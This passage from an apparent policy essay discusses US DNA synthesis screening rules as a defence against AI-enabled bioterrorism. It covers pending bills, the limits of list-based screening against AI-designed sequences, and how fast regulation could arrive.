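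Congress could close the gap. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were pending in November. Major American DNA suppliers support a law that covers the whole market, and NTI wants Congress to combine the bills and apply the rules to every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money.

*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty if foreign suppliers have to screen orders to sell in the United States. But a supplier that does not need American customers could ignore those rules. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures.

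Screening also has a technical weakness. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025) warned that screening against a fixed list would miss any dangerous organism not on it. The main American list had 63 entries, or about 150 with export-controlled items added. CSIS thought AI could not yet design such unlisted organisms but might later be able to. It recommended judging sequences partly by what they do. NTI wants NIST to test screening systems against sequences designed by AI.

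DNA screening complicates the objection to extraordinary government powers. It guards against a harm that has not yet happened, it burdens suppliers who have done nothing wrong, and the current rules came from the White House rather than Congress. That makes it at least somewhat extraordinary by Kapoor and Narayanan's own criteria. Yet they recommend better screening, and they are right to, because it places little burden on honest customers and would still be useful if no AI company restricted anything. How much a restriction burdens legitimate users is probably a better test than whether it is precautionary.

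The main problem is speed. Toner judged in 2025 that the adaptation buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices create known pathogens. If Congress passes a law early in 2027 and the Commerce Department takes the full year NTI would allow for writing the rules, the rules will not bind private buyers until 2028.
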